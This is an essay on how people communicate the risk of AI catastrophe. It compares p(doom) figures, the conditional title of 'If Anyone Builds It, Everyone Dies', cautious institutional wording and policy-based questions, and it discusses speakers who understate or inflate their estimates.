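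Some people who worry about AI want to stop using explicit probabilities of catastrophe. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argues that these numbers seem weird to most people, and that when a speaker uses one to support a claim that also seems weird, listeners reject both. King says that campaigners convinced the world of the dangers of nuclear war and climate change without relying on specific probabilities, and recommends plain warnings such as "It's risky". King calls the argument, which is based partly on disputes on Twitter, "complete speculation".

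A reader who replied to *Stop talking about p(doom)* thought that saying "It's risky" would invite the response that all technologies are risky and we are still alive. The reader saw no way to answer that without probabilities. This is a serious problem for King's advice, because people who warn about extinction are claiming that AI is far more dangerous than other technologies, and "risky" doesn't convey that.

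The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer a number for the risk of AI catastrophe. He said he wasn't very confident in his answer, and that asking for off-the-cuff figures makes them seem more important than they are. Declining avoids false precision, but listeners can't tell whether he thinks the risk is 1% or 50%.

### A title without a number

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an outcome and a condition but no probability or date. It also leaves out part of the condition, because their claim is about superintelligence built with modern methods.

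Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't think disaster is inevitable, since they believe governments could stop anyone from building superintelligence. But Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* says they expect AI research to "inevitably" produce it. The reviewer overlooked the "if", the most important word in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Reason also quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying they "do not mean that as hyperbole". *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that they didn't mean to express complete certainty either. It compares the book's title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend. When an interviewer on the podcast Clearer Thinking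 summed up the argument as AI "might" kill us, Soares said it was a bit stronger than that.

Yudkowsky has long disliked p(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he gives five objections:

1. A useful figure would depend on what people do about the danger.
2. People who give the same number may have completely different ideas of how AI will develop.
3. People's intuitions about the odds are rough, and forcing them into a number may distort their thinking.
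4. Most people haven't had the training in forecasting that they would need to give a meaningful number.
5. People use the number like an astrological sign, which makes it harder to think calmly about the facts.

The title of Yudkowsky's book is conditional, so it meets the first objection. It doesn't meet the second, because two people can agree that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence and still disagree about how or why. One commenter on the thread thought it would be crazy to discuss an AI takeover without ever estimating its probability, especially for someone with opinions as strong as Yudkowsky's.

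Reviewers mostly objected to the authors' confidence. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) found the argument compelling but called the authors outliers, since others who worry about AI put the risk much lower. Readers can't learn that from the book's title. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the title led them to expect a book full of evidence, which they didn't find. These three have a stake in the question, because critics say their own AI work endangers the world. The book's claim can be falsified, but only if people build superintelligence with current methods and survive.

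The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer adds that an overconfident, serial doom-monger can still be right. The failed prediction is a good reason to doubt Yudkowsky's confidence, but it doesn't refute his arguments about AI.

*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies to a blogger who had called the book's authors overconfident. It defends their wording by arguing that the book's thesis is that everyone will die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. This is a fair account of what the book sets out to prove, but people who say flatly that something will happen also give the impression that they are nearly certain. Here that impression is accurate, because the authors say on their website that everyone will die "with very high probability"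 unless governments intervene.

The comparison with poison shows when a categorical warning is good enough. If you thought there was only a 10% chance that your friend's vial held poison, you would still shout, because your friend would lose nothing by putting it down. But if the vial might instead hold a medicine your friend badly needed, your friend would need to know the odds. Similarly, people who expect little benefit from superintelligence can act on the title alone, but those who think it might cure most diseases need a probability, even a rough one.

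### Cautious statements from institutions

The International AI Safety Report takes the opposite approach, calling loss of control a danger of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". Readers learn from such a statement what a large group of experts can agree on and why they disagree about the rest, but they can't tell how worried any of the experts are.

Schneider recommended documents like this. He told readers confused by his quarrel with Simon to consult the IPCC's assessments, in which words like "all" and "every" are scarce. But these assessments reach few people. Curry quotes a television debate shortly before Schneider's death in which an audience member said he had never heard a moderate climate scientist criticise doomsday claims. Schneider replied that most IPCC scientists were moderate, but they weren't usually very articulate and didn't often appear in the media.

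The table shows how each kind of message fails if the speaker has misjudged the danger.

| Message | If the danger is much smaller | If the danger is much greater |
|---|---|---|
| "I put the risk at 10%" | People worry too much, and humanity's survival barely counts against the speaker | People take precautions that suit a 10% risk, which aren't enough |
| "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | People may give up large benefits for little extra safety | The title has already predicted the worst, so it can't understate the danger |
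| "The likelihood is uncertain but the harm could be extreme" | Governments may study a minor problem for too long | The institution mentioned the danger, but too mildly to make many people act |

In the same debate, Schneider combined a cautious report with a blunt opinion. He said a scientist's job was to report the risks, including the best and worst cases, not to judge whether they were acceptable. He then said that he personally didn't take 10% risks with the planet's life-support system, and that this reflected his own values. A member of an AI panel could similarly say, "We couldn't agree on a probability. My own guess is 10%, and I don't think anyone should take that risk on other people's behalf."

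### Asking for a policy instead of a probability

Instead of asking people for their p(doom), Yudkowsky suggests asking, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" Someone who sees no danger can answer that no policy is needed.

One commenter answered that if human-level AI would require models vastly larger than today's, they wanted a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by a military treaty between China and the United States. If a training run costing less than $50 million would be enough, they thought there might be no policy that worked. A p(doom) alone would not have shown how much this person's view depends on the cost of building the technology.

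Other commenters found the question unclear and asked whether the policy was for one government, the United Nations or the heads of the leading AI companies. One asked why it had to be a single policy when several partial measures might work together. Another replied that a package of measures counts as a policy.

A harder problem is that any policy would leave some risk. One commenter asked whether Yudkowsky wanted a policy that reduced the chance of extinction to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. Without a target, two people could name different policies just because they would tolerate different levels of risk. A defender compared asking for a policy to asking how to fix a door, to which "replace the broken hinge" is a good answer. A critic replied that predicting the future is much harder than fixing doors, and that nobody in 1920 could sensibly have named the minimum policy that would stop Germany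 invading France for 50 years.

Forlini complained that Jacob Coxon's warning didn't help people who want to know what to do. Yudkowsky's question helps them more than p(doom) does. But the answer "a permanent worldwide halt" would require great sacrifices, and people can't judge whether it is worth them unless they are also told how likely extinction would be without it.

### Figures lowered to sound reasonable

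In the television debate, Schneider said that some scientists overstate risks and others understate them. His critics worried about overstatement, but a speaker who wants people to listen may also have reason to understate a risk. A researcher who believes there is a 40% chance of extinction might say 10% on television because 40% would sound unhinged. Yudkowsky told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that humans have a long history of "not wanting to sound alarmist". He accepted that his own bluntness might put some people off.

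Understating a risk can mislead people as badly as exaggerating it. A precaution that is certain to prevent a catastrophe, and costs 20% as much as the catastrophe would, is worth taking if the risk is 40% but not if it is 10%. Researchers can also mislead one another. If ten of them privately believe the risk is 40% but all say 10%, each will think the other nine are much less worried, and may feel even less able to speak openly. All ten could truthfully say "more than 1%", but that would hide how high they think the risk is.

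It is hard to know how often people give lower estimates in public than in private. Coxon said that AI executives express more fear in private than in the press, but nobody seems to have compared the same people's public and anonymous estimates. People can also lower their public figure for reasons they state openly. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has said that his 10–20% allows for the views of people who disagree with him.

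Among people who already worry about AI, there can instead be pressure to give a higher figure, because, as King observes, many of them treat a high p(doom) as a sign of belonging. A researcher might be tempted to say 60% at an AI safety conference and 10% on television. The honest course is to give both audiences the same figure and explain any adjustment: "My own reading of the arguments gives 40%, but people I respect think it's much lower, so I say 20%."
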